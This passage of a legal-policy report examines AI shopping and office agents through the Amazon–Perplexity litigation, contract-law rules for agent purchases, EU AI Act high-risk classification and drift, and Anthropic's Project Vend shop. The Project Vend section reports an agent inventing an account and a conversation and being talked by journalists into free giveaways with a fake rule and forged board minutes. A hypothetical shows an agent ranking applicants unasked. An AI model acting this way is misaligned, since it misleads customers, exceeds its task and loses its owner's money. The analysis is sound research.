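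Both are primarily laws against hacking. Amazon wanted damages and an order to keep the agent out. It complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option, that it put customers' data at risk, and that Amazon had to spend money tracing and blocking it. A central dispute was over Perplexity's refusal to send a "user-agent string", a short label that identifies a browser to a website. An accurate label would have allowed Amazon to recognize and block the agent.

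### Is the user's permission enough?

Perplexity answered that customers may choose who helps them shop. CX Dive reported that Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor", such as an assistant who acts for them. In court, Perplexity added that none of its computers ever entered Amazon's systems, and that any intent to open an account was the user's.

Amazon replied that an account holder cannot let in someone the system's owner has expressly excluded. In its complaint, Amazon said that Perplexity's trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and sent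 a letter telling it to stop.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. In her view, Perplexity needed Amazon's authorization as well as the user's permission. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

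At the appeal hearing, one judge suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. Another said Congress had not really written the 1986 law to deal with AI, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity. The court focused on who was accessing Amazon and did not decide whether a user's permission can replace the website's. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis published by WSGR Data Advisor, describes how the Assistant works. The browser on the user's own computer retrieves the page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the Assistant and send back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser, but they never contact Amazon's servers.

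The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself cannot gain access, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for giving Perplexity access. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, said the conclusion was legally and technically correct.

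The ruling is more convincing on the federal law than on California's, which also covers causing access. Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions for each page, and a court could well consider that causing access. The judges acknowledged that the state law defines access more broadly but still treated the user as the person responsible.

They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), they reasoned that shoppers who choose to use the Assistant would blame it, not Amazon, for a worse experience.

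### Amazon turns to its terms of service

The decision depends heavily on where the browser runs. If a provider runs the browser in its own data center, its servers contact Amazon directly, and the Ninth Circuit's description no longer fits. The user might notice no difference, since they give the same instruction and password either way. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their tools use.

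On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The injunction is therefore gone, but the lawsuit continues in the district court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that data from its own servers contradicted. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) notes that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

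Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon said that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice saying that an unauthorized agent was breaching the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

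Those words point to the customer, and so does a footnote in the August ruling, which says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. He thinks websites need legal backing to keep out hostile software, but if every site can turn its preferences into contract terms, people may incur liability by accident when they browse.

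Oddly, the user who typed "buy me a printer" may be legally responsible for Perplexity's choice not to send a label. Amazon is unlikely to sue its own customers for shopping through an agent, and closing an account would be simpler.

The access dispute can arise without a purchase. An agent that only checked an order history would also enter a password-protected account, so computer-access law is already hard to apply at level 1.

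### When does an agent's purchase bind its user?

Contract law dealt with automated purchases long before language models existed. In the United States the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the Uniform Law Commission drafted in 1999 and every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that independently starts an action or responds to one, without a person reviewing it.

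Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. This covers, for example, a shopping agent that orders from an online store whose own software accepts the order. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being.

Section 14 removes an objection to the contract, but other law decides its terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which makes the order the user's. According to the drafters' official comments, a program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

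The more recent UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, takes the same starting point. It has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it, with or without changes. Under the model law, a contract cannot be challenged merely because no person reviewed the automated system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes those actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out.

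The Model Law also bars the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Both conditions must hold, so a user surprised by an order still has to pay if it looked normal to the shop.

### Ten printers instead of one

Suppose a user tells an agent to "buy a printer for under 200 euros". The agent finds one for 180 euros, enters ten in the quantity box and pays 1,800 euros. The user expected to spend 180 euros, so the dispute is over the other 1,620 euros.

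If the sale took place in the United States, the user would have a contract for ten printers under UETA. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's software if that software gave no chance to correct the error and the individual promptly reports it and returns the goods. But here the user's own software made the error, and the store probably displayed the quantity before payment, although only the agent saw it.

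Section 10 then leaves the matter to the general law of mistake. In American law, a buyer who alone was mistaken can usually cancel only if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The buyer must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake. A small office might well want ten printers, so the store has no reason to suspect a mistake, as it would if someone ordered a thousand printers to a one-bedroom flat.

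German law is more generous to the person who made the mistake. Someone who expresses something they did not mean can cancel the contract, but must compensate the other side for costs incurred in relying on it. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a seller cancel the sale of a laptop after a software fault changed the correctly entered price of 2,650 euros to 245. The printer user never gave the store a quantity, and the agent produced the whole order, so a court might treat that case differently.

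A consumer in the EU seldom needs any of these arguments. The Consumer Rights Directive gives online buyers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase without giving a reason. The store must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays to send the goods back.

| Rule | Who bears the loss | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 14 | The user, who has a contract for ten | Whether section 10 could help a user who worded the instruction badly |
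| American law of mistake | The user, unless the store had reason to notice | What a store "has reason to know" when its software accepts orders that no employee reads |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | The user, unless the order was unexpected and the store should have realized it | Whether a user can call an error unexpected if agents often make it |
| German law of mistake | The user can cancel but pays the store's wasted costs | Whether an agent's own wrong choice counts as the user's mistake |
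| EU right of withdrawal | The store refunds the consumer, who usually pays return postage | Whether the store has properly informed a buyer when only software read the page |

The right of withdrawal does not protect businesses, so the café owner from the earlier example would have to keep the ten printers unless the store accepted returns. It also does not cover hotel rooms or event tickets for specific dates. An agent that books ten rooms instead of one could cost a consumer far more than one that buys ten printers, because the consumer could return the printers.

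Payment rules may help the user catch the error earlier. For many online payments, EU law requires the bank to have the payer confirm the amount and recipient. A user who sees "1,800 euros" on a phone has one clear decision to make, and people seem to handle that better than a stream of small approvals. But a user who confirms the amount without reading it will struggle to blame the agent afterwards.

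These rules settle only the dispute between the user and the store. Whether the user can recover the money from the company that built the agent is a question of liability, and the company's terms of service will probably try to exclude such a claim.

### Why older contract law often fits better

UETA describes a shopping agent more accurately than the EU AI Act does, even though it is a quarter of a century older than the Act's main duties. Section 14 of UETA expressly covers transactions that nobody reviews, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act relies on someone who can oversee the system. Contract law also applies regardless of an agent's intended purpose or risk category. The outcome depends on who used the software, what that person and the other party agreed to, and what each could have known.

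Contract law can do this because its task is smaller. Courts applying it only have to decide which of two parties pays after something has gone wrong. It does not require anyone to build a safer agent, and a store that receives a mistaken order for ten printers has little reason to complain.

Section 14 also fits AI agents less well than its wording suggests. UETA's drafters assumed software that works only within its preset programming. They foresaw in their comments that electronic agents might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to cover them. That resolves whether a contract exists. Mistake is harder to resolve, because the law of mistake depends on what somebody knew or intended.

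Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs exchanged ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and the trader, B2C2, sued. No person had known about the trades when they happened, so the court looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software had known and intended. The majority found that he had not tried to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood. One judge dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

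This method works for a program that follows fixed rules, since its programmer decided in advance what it would do at a given price. But no programmer decided that the agent should buy ten printers. The user asked for one, and the developer trained a model to handle all kinds of requests, so looking for a guilty or mistaken mind would not help. The Model Law's test suits agents better because it compares what the user could expect with what the store could notice, but courts must still decide how much unreliability a user should expect.

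The Ninth Circuit and UETA's drafters both call software a tool. This keeps responsibility with a person or company, as Moffatt's case did, but it can put a heavy burden on whoever holds the tool. An airline can test its chatbot before customers use it. A consumer cannot realistically test a shopping agent, and may have less idea than its developer of how often it gets quantities wrong. (A human assistant who exceeds instructions does not always bind an employer, which is one reason scholars look to agency law for reforms.)

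### What consumer authorities expect

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance in March 2026 for businesses that use AI agents to deal with consumers. Consumer law applies in the same way whether a customer deals with a person or an agent, and a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA advises businesses to be open about using AI, prepare the agent to follow consumer law, monitor what it does and correct problems quickly. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court.

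Moffatt's case would have come out the same way under the CMA's position, which extends easily to an agent's actions. If a store's agent promises a refund and then refuses it, or signs a customer up for a subscription nobody requested, the store cannot blame the software supplier.

The guidance is less helpful when the agent belongs to the customer. Consumer law usually protects a person from a trader who misleads or pressures them. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is generally unfair only if it is likely to affect the decisions of an average consumer. An agent might buy too early because of a false countdown timer that the consumer never sees. A regulator could argue that the timer still distorted the consumer's purchase, but the usual test is based on how people react, and an agent may be misled by things that people would ignore.

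The company that supplies the shopping agent could also favor sellers that pay it commission. EU law prohibits search results that hide paid rankings. But an agent that buys a printer may never show the user a list of results, so the commission could influence the purchase without the user seeing it. The general rules against misleading omissions would still apply to the supplier. They offer a reasonable basis for a case, but less certainty than an express ban.

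The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act would be an obvious place to deal with this. The Commission's work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Commission's 2025 consultation on the act focused on manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalization, influencer marketing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Most of these concern how a screen affects the person looking at it. A rule for agents would need to cover software that reads the screen in a person's place, and require an agent's supplier to disclose commissions before the agent buys.

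## An agent with no fixed purpose: high-risk classification in the EU

Contract law binds the user of a shopping agent regardless of what the developer built the agent for. By contrast, the strictest duties in the EU AI Act depend on a system's purpose, and many agents are sold without a specific purpose.

Suppose a company buys an agent that the vendor advertises for email, documents and calendars. Months later, a manager with sixty applications for a bookkeeping job tells it to "rank these and give me the best five". The agent compares the applications in the mailbox with the job advertisement and returns a list. The manager interviews the first five, and the applicant in sixth place never learns that software ranked the applications. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but not office assistance.

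### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 makes a system high-risk in two ways. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain both. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product, as it does for many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers systems whose intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named within each area count. Under employment, for example, point 4(a) names recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

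The provider must classify the system before selling it. If the purpose includes hiring, then according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, the provider must run risk and quality management systems, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation and instructions, register the system in a public EU database and monitor it after sale. The employer must arrange human oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant may also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

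If the purpose doesn't include hiring or any other listed use, none of these duties apply. Data protection and equality law still protect the applicant, but nobody has to test the ranking for bias before using it.

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments from July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, when the timeline was last updated in October 2026.

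Article 111(2) generally exempts systems already on the market before a cut-off date, but only until their design changes significantly. A vendor that regularly rebuilds its agent could not rely on the exemption for long.

### Which office tasks count as recruitment?

Article 6(3) exempts some systems even though their purpose is on the list. The exemption applies if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has finished, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. It never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning.

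The European Commission's help desk for the Act has published examples from employment. Applied to the office agent, they suggest these results:

| Request | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "Put these CVs in a database I can search" | Exempt |
| "Confirm to everyone that we have their application" | Exempt |
| "Check that the lawyers are registered with the bar" | Exempt, if the answer is only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
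| "Find interview times that suit everybody" | Exempt, because the task is purely logistical |
| "Look for suitable people on professional networks" | High-risk |
| "Rank the applicants" | High-risk |
| "Search their online history and flag any risks" | High-risk, and the profiling rules out an exemption |

Classification also depends on who the system works for. An agent that ranks vacancies for a job seeker falls outside point 4(a), although it may compare the same CVs with the same job descriptions as a recruiter's agent.

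Each of these examples is a separate product with one function, but a general agent can receive all seven requests in a morning. The European Commission's draft guidelines deal with this by classifying several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A component that would be exempt on its own then loses its exemption. The Commission applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the rules by having one agent extract data from CVs, another score it and a third sort the scores.

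The wording of this rule should be clarified. One paragraph limits the rule to linked actions with a high-risk purpose, but another can be read as denying the exemption to any part of an agentic system, even a tool that only converts file formats. The first version makes more sense, because a file converter does not become more dangerous when an agent operates it.

Human involvement does not change the class either. The manager in the example chose whom to invite and could have ignored the list, but under the draft a ranking only has to influence the decision appreciably. Requiring a person to approve the result is part of complying with the high-risk rules and does not exempt a system from them. The draft treats human involvement only as minor evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory.

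An agent given an exempt scheduling task can easily end up doing high-risk work. Suppose the manager writes, "Set up interviews with the bookkeeping applicants next week," and there are sixty applicants for ten free slots. A scheduling program would need someone to name the ten people, but an agent might read the applications and choose them itself. It would then be selecting candidates, though the manager never asked for a ranking and may not know that the agent made one.

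### How a vendor can exclude hiring

The draft guidelines make it difficult for the vendor of a general agent to claim that it never intended high-risk uses. If the vendor presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the vendor's materials, so prohibiting use for hiring in the terms of service does not help if the vendor's examples or marketing promote that use.

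In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper describes the effect as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be hard to rebut. The presumption would probably cover many general assistants sold today, since their providers advertise them for almost any kind of work.

In a guide written a month before the draft appeared, Nannini and colleagues describe two options for a company that sells a general agent platform. The company can exclude uses in fields such as employment, credit and healthcare, through both its contract and technical barriers, or it can design the platform to meet the strictest duties that any foreseeable use would trigger. The draft does not expressly require a technical barrier, but a contract alone would do little to stop the manager in the example, who has probably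 never read it. The agent could refuse to rank applicants, but it would first have to recognize the task. It might not, because sixty CVs attached to emails look much like any other documents, and the manager might ask only for "the strongest five".

The Commission's approach is open to a legal objection. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies, not on what the provider could foresee, and the Commission's draft excludes reasonably foreseeable misuse from that purpose. Yet the draft also relies on foreseeability to decide what a provider intended when the provider hasn't said. The same ranking of job applicants is therefore an intended use if the provider said nothing about hiring, but a misuse if the provider clearly excluded it.

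This is awkward, but the alternative is worse because, if silence kept a system out of the high-risk category, the vendor with the vaguest description would have the fewest duties. A company that advertises an agent for "any office task" has specified a purpose that includes hiring. The Commission's reading is weaker for a vendor that advertises an agent only for email and calendars and forgets to mention recruitment.

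Like the transparency guidelines, these are not binding. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the passages on general-purpose systems and agents could still change.

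### Who is responsible after the manager's request?

Article 25(1) can turn a customer into a provider. This happens if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last of these is the relevant one here, and the result depends on how the vendor sold the agent:

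- If the vendor marketed the agent for all office work, the draft treats it as high-risk from the start. The vendor is the provider and should have met the full set of duties before selling it. The employer remains a deployer.
- If the vendor clearly excluded hiring, the agent was not high-risk when it was sold. An employer that then makes it a recruitment tool changes its purpose and becomes the provider.

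DLA Piper instead takes the position that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on a provider's duties. This fits the second situation but fits the first poorly, because the Act makes the provider responsible for specifying the purpose.

It is also unclear whether one request is enough to change a purpose. If the personnel department connects the agent to its application system and writes standing instructions for ranking, it has plainly given the agent a new purpose. A manager who types a one-sentence request has arguably just misused it. But if single requests never counted, an employer could rank every applicant for years, one request at a time, without anyone taking on a provider's duties for hiring. A sensible test would be whether the employer organized or tolerated the practice. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines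 on Article 25, which could settle this.

An employer that becomes the provider must document how the system works and show that it is accurate and robust, even though it did not build the agent and probably cannot inspect the model. Article 25(2) addresses this by requiring the first provider to cooperate with the new one. Under the 2024 text, the first provider had to supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Digital Omnibus has since revised the duty and its exception, so a company negotiating with a vendor now needs the amended wording.

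The 2024 version of the exception worked badly for general agents. A vendor that excluded hiring clearly enough to avoid high-risk status would usually also have avoided the duty to help the employer. The employer would then have had all of a provider's duties but no right under this paragraph to the information needed to perform them. Lilian Edwards had raised the same objection to the early drafts.

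The exception is defensible, since a vendor that says "do not use this for hiring" should not have to pay for the paperwork of a customer who uses it for hiring anyway. In practice, the exception means that most employers should not turn a general agent into a recruitment tool. They can buy a product whose provider has assessed it for hiring, and deny the general agent access to the folder where applications arrive.

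### When the agent changes without an update

Suppose the employer accepts the role of provider, has the agent assessed and uses it for every vacancy. The agent keeps notes on whom the manager invites. By autumn it ranks graduates of one college higher because the manager liked two of them in spring, even though nobody has installed a new version or changed an instruction.

Researchers call this behavioral drift. Its legal importance depends on Article 3(23), which defines a substantial modification. The definition has three parts:

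1. The system changes after the provider has put it on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
3. The change affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) makes an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The employer could therefore plan for some learning. It might let the agent remember which days the manager prefers for interviews, but prevent notes on past candidates from affecting later rankings.

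Lawyers could disagree about whether a growing memory changes the system, since the notes resemble ordinary input, like another CV, and the model stays the same. But the exception for planned learning would have little purpose if learning never counted as a change. The Act's definition of an AI system also mentions adaptiveness after deployment, which Nannini and colleagues read as covering accumulated memory. It seems more likely that the college preference would count as a change, at least if it made the ranking discriminatory or less accurate.

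Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". A provider that cannot trace how an agent's behavior has changed cannot tell whether the change is an adaptation it anticipated or a substantial modification. It therefore has no basis for saying that the original assessment still describes the agent in use.

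The argument is sound, but it applies only to drift that is "untraceable". The employer in this example could save dated copies of the agent's notes and have the agent rank the same hundred fictional applications every month. If the fictional graduates of one college began to rise in the ranking, someone could look through the notes for the reason. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so each test would need several runs to separate drift from chance. The employer could also erase the notes after each vacancy, but the agent would then lose anything useful it had learned.

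Such tests work because ranking is a narrow task whose results people can compare. An agent told to "keep the company properly staffed" might advertise, search for candidates, interview them and revise its own methods over a year. No fixed set of test cases would cover all this. The company that supplies the underlying model may also replace it remotely, so the agent's behavior can change for reasons its notes do not show. Drift is therefore a much greater obstacle at level 5 than for an agent that ranks CVs on request.

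### How much of this did chatbots already cause?

Most of the classification problem existed before agents, and classification by purpose already fails at level 0 on the scale of action levels. If the manager had pasted the sixty applications into a chatbot and asked for the best five, the legal questions about the vendor's marketing, the disclaimer and the employer's new role would have been the same. DLA Piper uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as its examples when discussing the draft's rule on general-purpose systems.

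Classification was difficult even for software with a fixed purpose. In a March 2023 study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, examined 106 AI systems used in business functions. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not clearly classify nearly 40%. Employment was among the areas with many unclear cases.

That figure is out of date. The institute worked from drafts of the Act, before lawmakers settled the exemptions in Article 6(3) and three years before the Commission published its long list of examples. Those examples would probably resolve many of the unclear cases, but they help less with an office agent, because its purpose depends on what someone asks it to do next.

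An agent can still start selecting applicants as an unrequested step in another task, as in the scheduling example, whereas a person has to decide to use a chatbot for hiring. An agent can also act on its own ranking, for instance by sending fifty-five rejections before the manager has read the list. If it records the results of its own actions, it has more opportunities to reinforce an early mistake than a chatbot with a memory, although the chatbot can drift too.

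### Rules that depend on the developer

Two American states avoid the question of purpose by regulating the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that also had annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents.

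New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul aligned its thresholds with California's.

The EU uses a similar trigger alongside Annex III. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. The extra duties do not depend on what customers do with the model.

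Here is how each trigger applies to the office agent:

| Trigger | What decides | Effect of the manager's request | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Intended purpose | Can change the agent's class and make the employer the provider | Harmful uses that are not on the list |
| EU systemic-risk rules | The model's capabilities, presumed from training compute | None | Risks that arise from tools added to a smaller model |
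| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Training compute, and the developer's revenue for the main duties | None | Vendors and employers that build on someone else's model |

A trigger based on the developer has advantages for agents. Nobody has to guess what a manager will ask an agent to do, and a developer cannot avoid the rules by describing its product differently. Long before customers connect a model to their mailboxes, its developer also knows roughly how much computing power it has used.

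However, training compute is an indirect measure of what an agent can do. A small model with access to a company's payroll may do more damage there than a far larger one that can only answer questions. A vendor can turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, without further training, so the model stays on the same side of the compute threshold. A revenue threshold spares start-ups a burden they could hardly carry, but it also exempts a small company with a very capable model from the main duties.

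Neither state law would help the applicant ranked sixth. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. An unfair ranking falls far below that threshold, and the act was not meant to cover it.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have applied the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated systems that make or assist decisions about applicants. These rules depend on how the employer uses the software, not on whether the vendor sold it for recruitment or for managing calendars. They do not require anyone to assess the agent before it is sold, but an employer that relied on a discriminatory ranking could not defend itself by citing the vendor's description of the product.

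## An agent that runs a shop: accuracy tests and request filters

Providers of high-risk systems have to show that the systems perform well enough. This is feasible for an agent that ranks CVs, because people can compare its rankings with their own. It is much harder for an agent with an open-ended goal, such as running a shop at a profit. The AI Act covers performance partly in terms of accuracy, and developers try to prevent misuse partly by filtering requests, but both methods work best on one answer at a time.

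### Claude as a shopkeeper

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the chat service Slack. Staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesaler. The agent's instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, which puts it at level 5.

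The shop lost money. Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones. But it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days.

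On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know what caused this behavior.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the follow-up report from December, says the agent could also see what each item had cost, keep customer records and use a web browser, but a person still had to approve purchases. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

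Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals.

### Journalists against the machine

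In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal try the system for three weeks. The reporter Joanna Stern stocked the machine herself and described the results in an article republished by To Vima. The first version ran on the older Sonnet 3.7. It started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

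Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Over more than 140 messages, one persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and Claudius announced a free-for-all. Another cited a made-up company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. By the time it had also bought and given away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, it was more than $1,000 in the red. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either someone approved the purchase or the limit failed.

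The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash, resisted for a while but failed after a more elaborate deception. A journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the $1,000 loss and the free PlayStation to this improved system, but Stern places both in the first week, under the older model.

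### How do newer models do?

Lukas Petersson, Andon's chief executive, said of the office machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). By June 2026 Andon had also put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden.

An agent did less well on a larger job, when about 25 Fortune journalists sent it dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It did reject a forged letter similar to the trick that had worked at the Wall Street Journal. The San Francisco shop was losing money fast in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

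Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average result, at $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a good human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. Current models can therefore keep a simple simulated business profitable for a year, but they miss most of the available profit.

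### Accuracy needs an answer key

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the system's accuracy levels and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

An agent that runs a vending machine is not high-risk, but one that manages a shop may also hire people. Lichtenberg reports that when Andon's café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. An agent intended for recruitment in the EU is generally high-risk, so it will have to meet Article 15.

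An accuracy test compares a system's answers with correct ones. If a program sorts 1,000 labelled photos and gets 970 right, it is 97% accurate. Gardhouse and colleagues object that many tasks for agents have no such standard. Their example is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. A shop has some decisions with a correct answer and many without one:

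| Decision | Is there a correct answer? |
|---|---|
| Which account customers should pay into | Yes, and Claudius got it wrong for a time |
| Whether a price covers the cost of an item | Yes, if the agent knows what it paid |
| Whether to raise the price of a popular fruit from $2.50 to $2.95 | Not without knowing how many people would have bought it at each price |
| Whether to refund an unhappy customer | The law may set a minimum, but beyond that generosity may or may not pay off |
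| Whether to stock metal cubes | Only in hindsight, since the business later made a profit on some of them |

Decisions made over a month of trading are also hard to judge because each one changes the situation for the next. Nobody can replay the same month with different prices to find out which were right. The month's profit is not a reliable measure either, since a sensible stock order can lose money in a cold week.

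Accuracy is still useful for the decisions in the first two rows, and a provider should test them. The lack of an answer key comes more from open-ended tasks than from tools. A chatbot that advises an official on housing assistance has the same problem, so the accuracy requirement can fail at level 0.

Measures of consistency have the same weaknesses as measures of accuracy and robustness because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, people usually measure consistency by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time. They consider robustness the most suitable of the Act's standards because it concerns stable behavior when conditions change. But they think the Act treats it too narrowly by emphasizing backups and fail-safe plans, which do little when an agent's objectives shift over time.

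Article 15(4) is worded more broadly than those examples. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people. An agent that abolishes discounts and then reintroduces them a few days later under pressure from customers arguably falls short of this.

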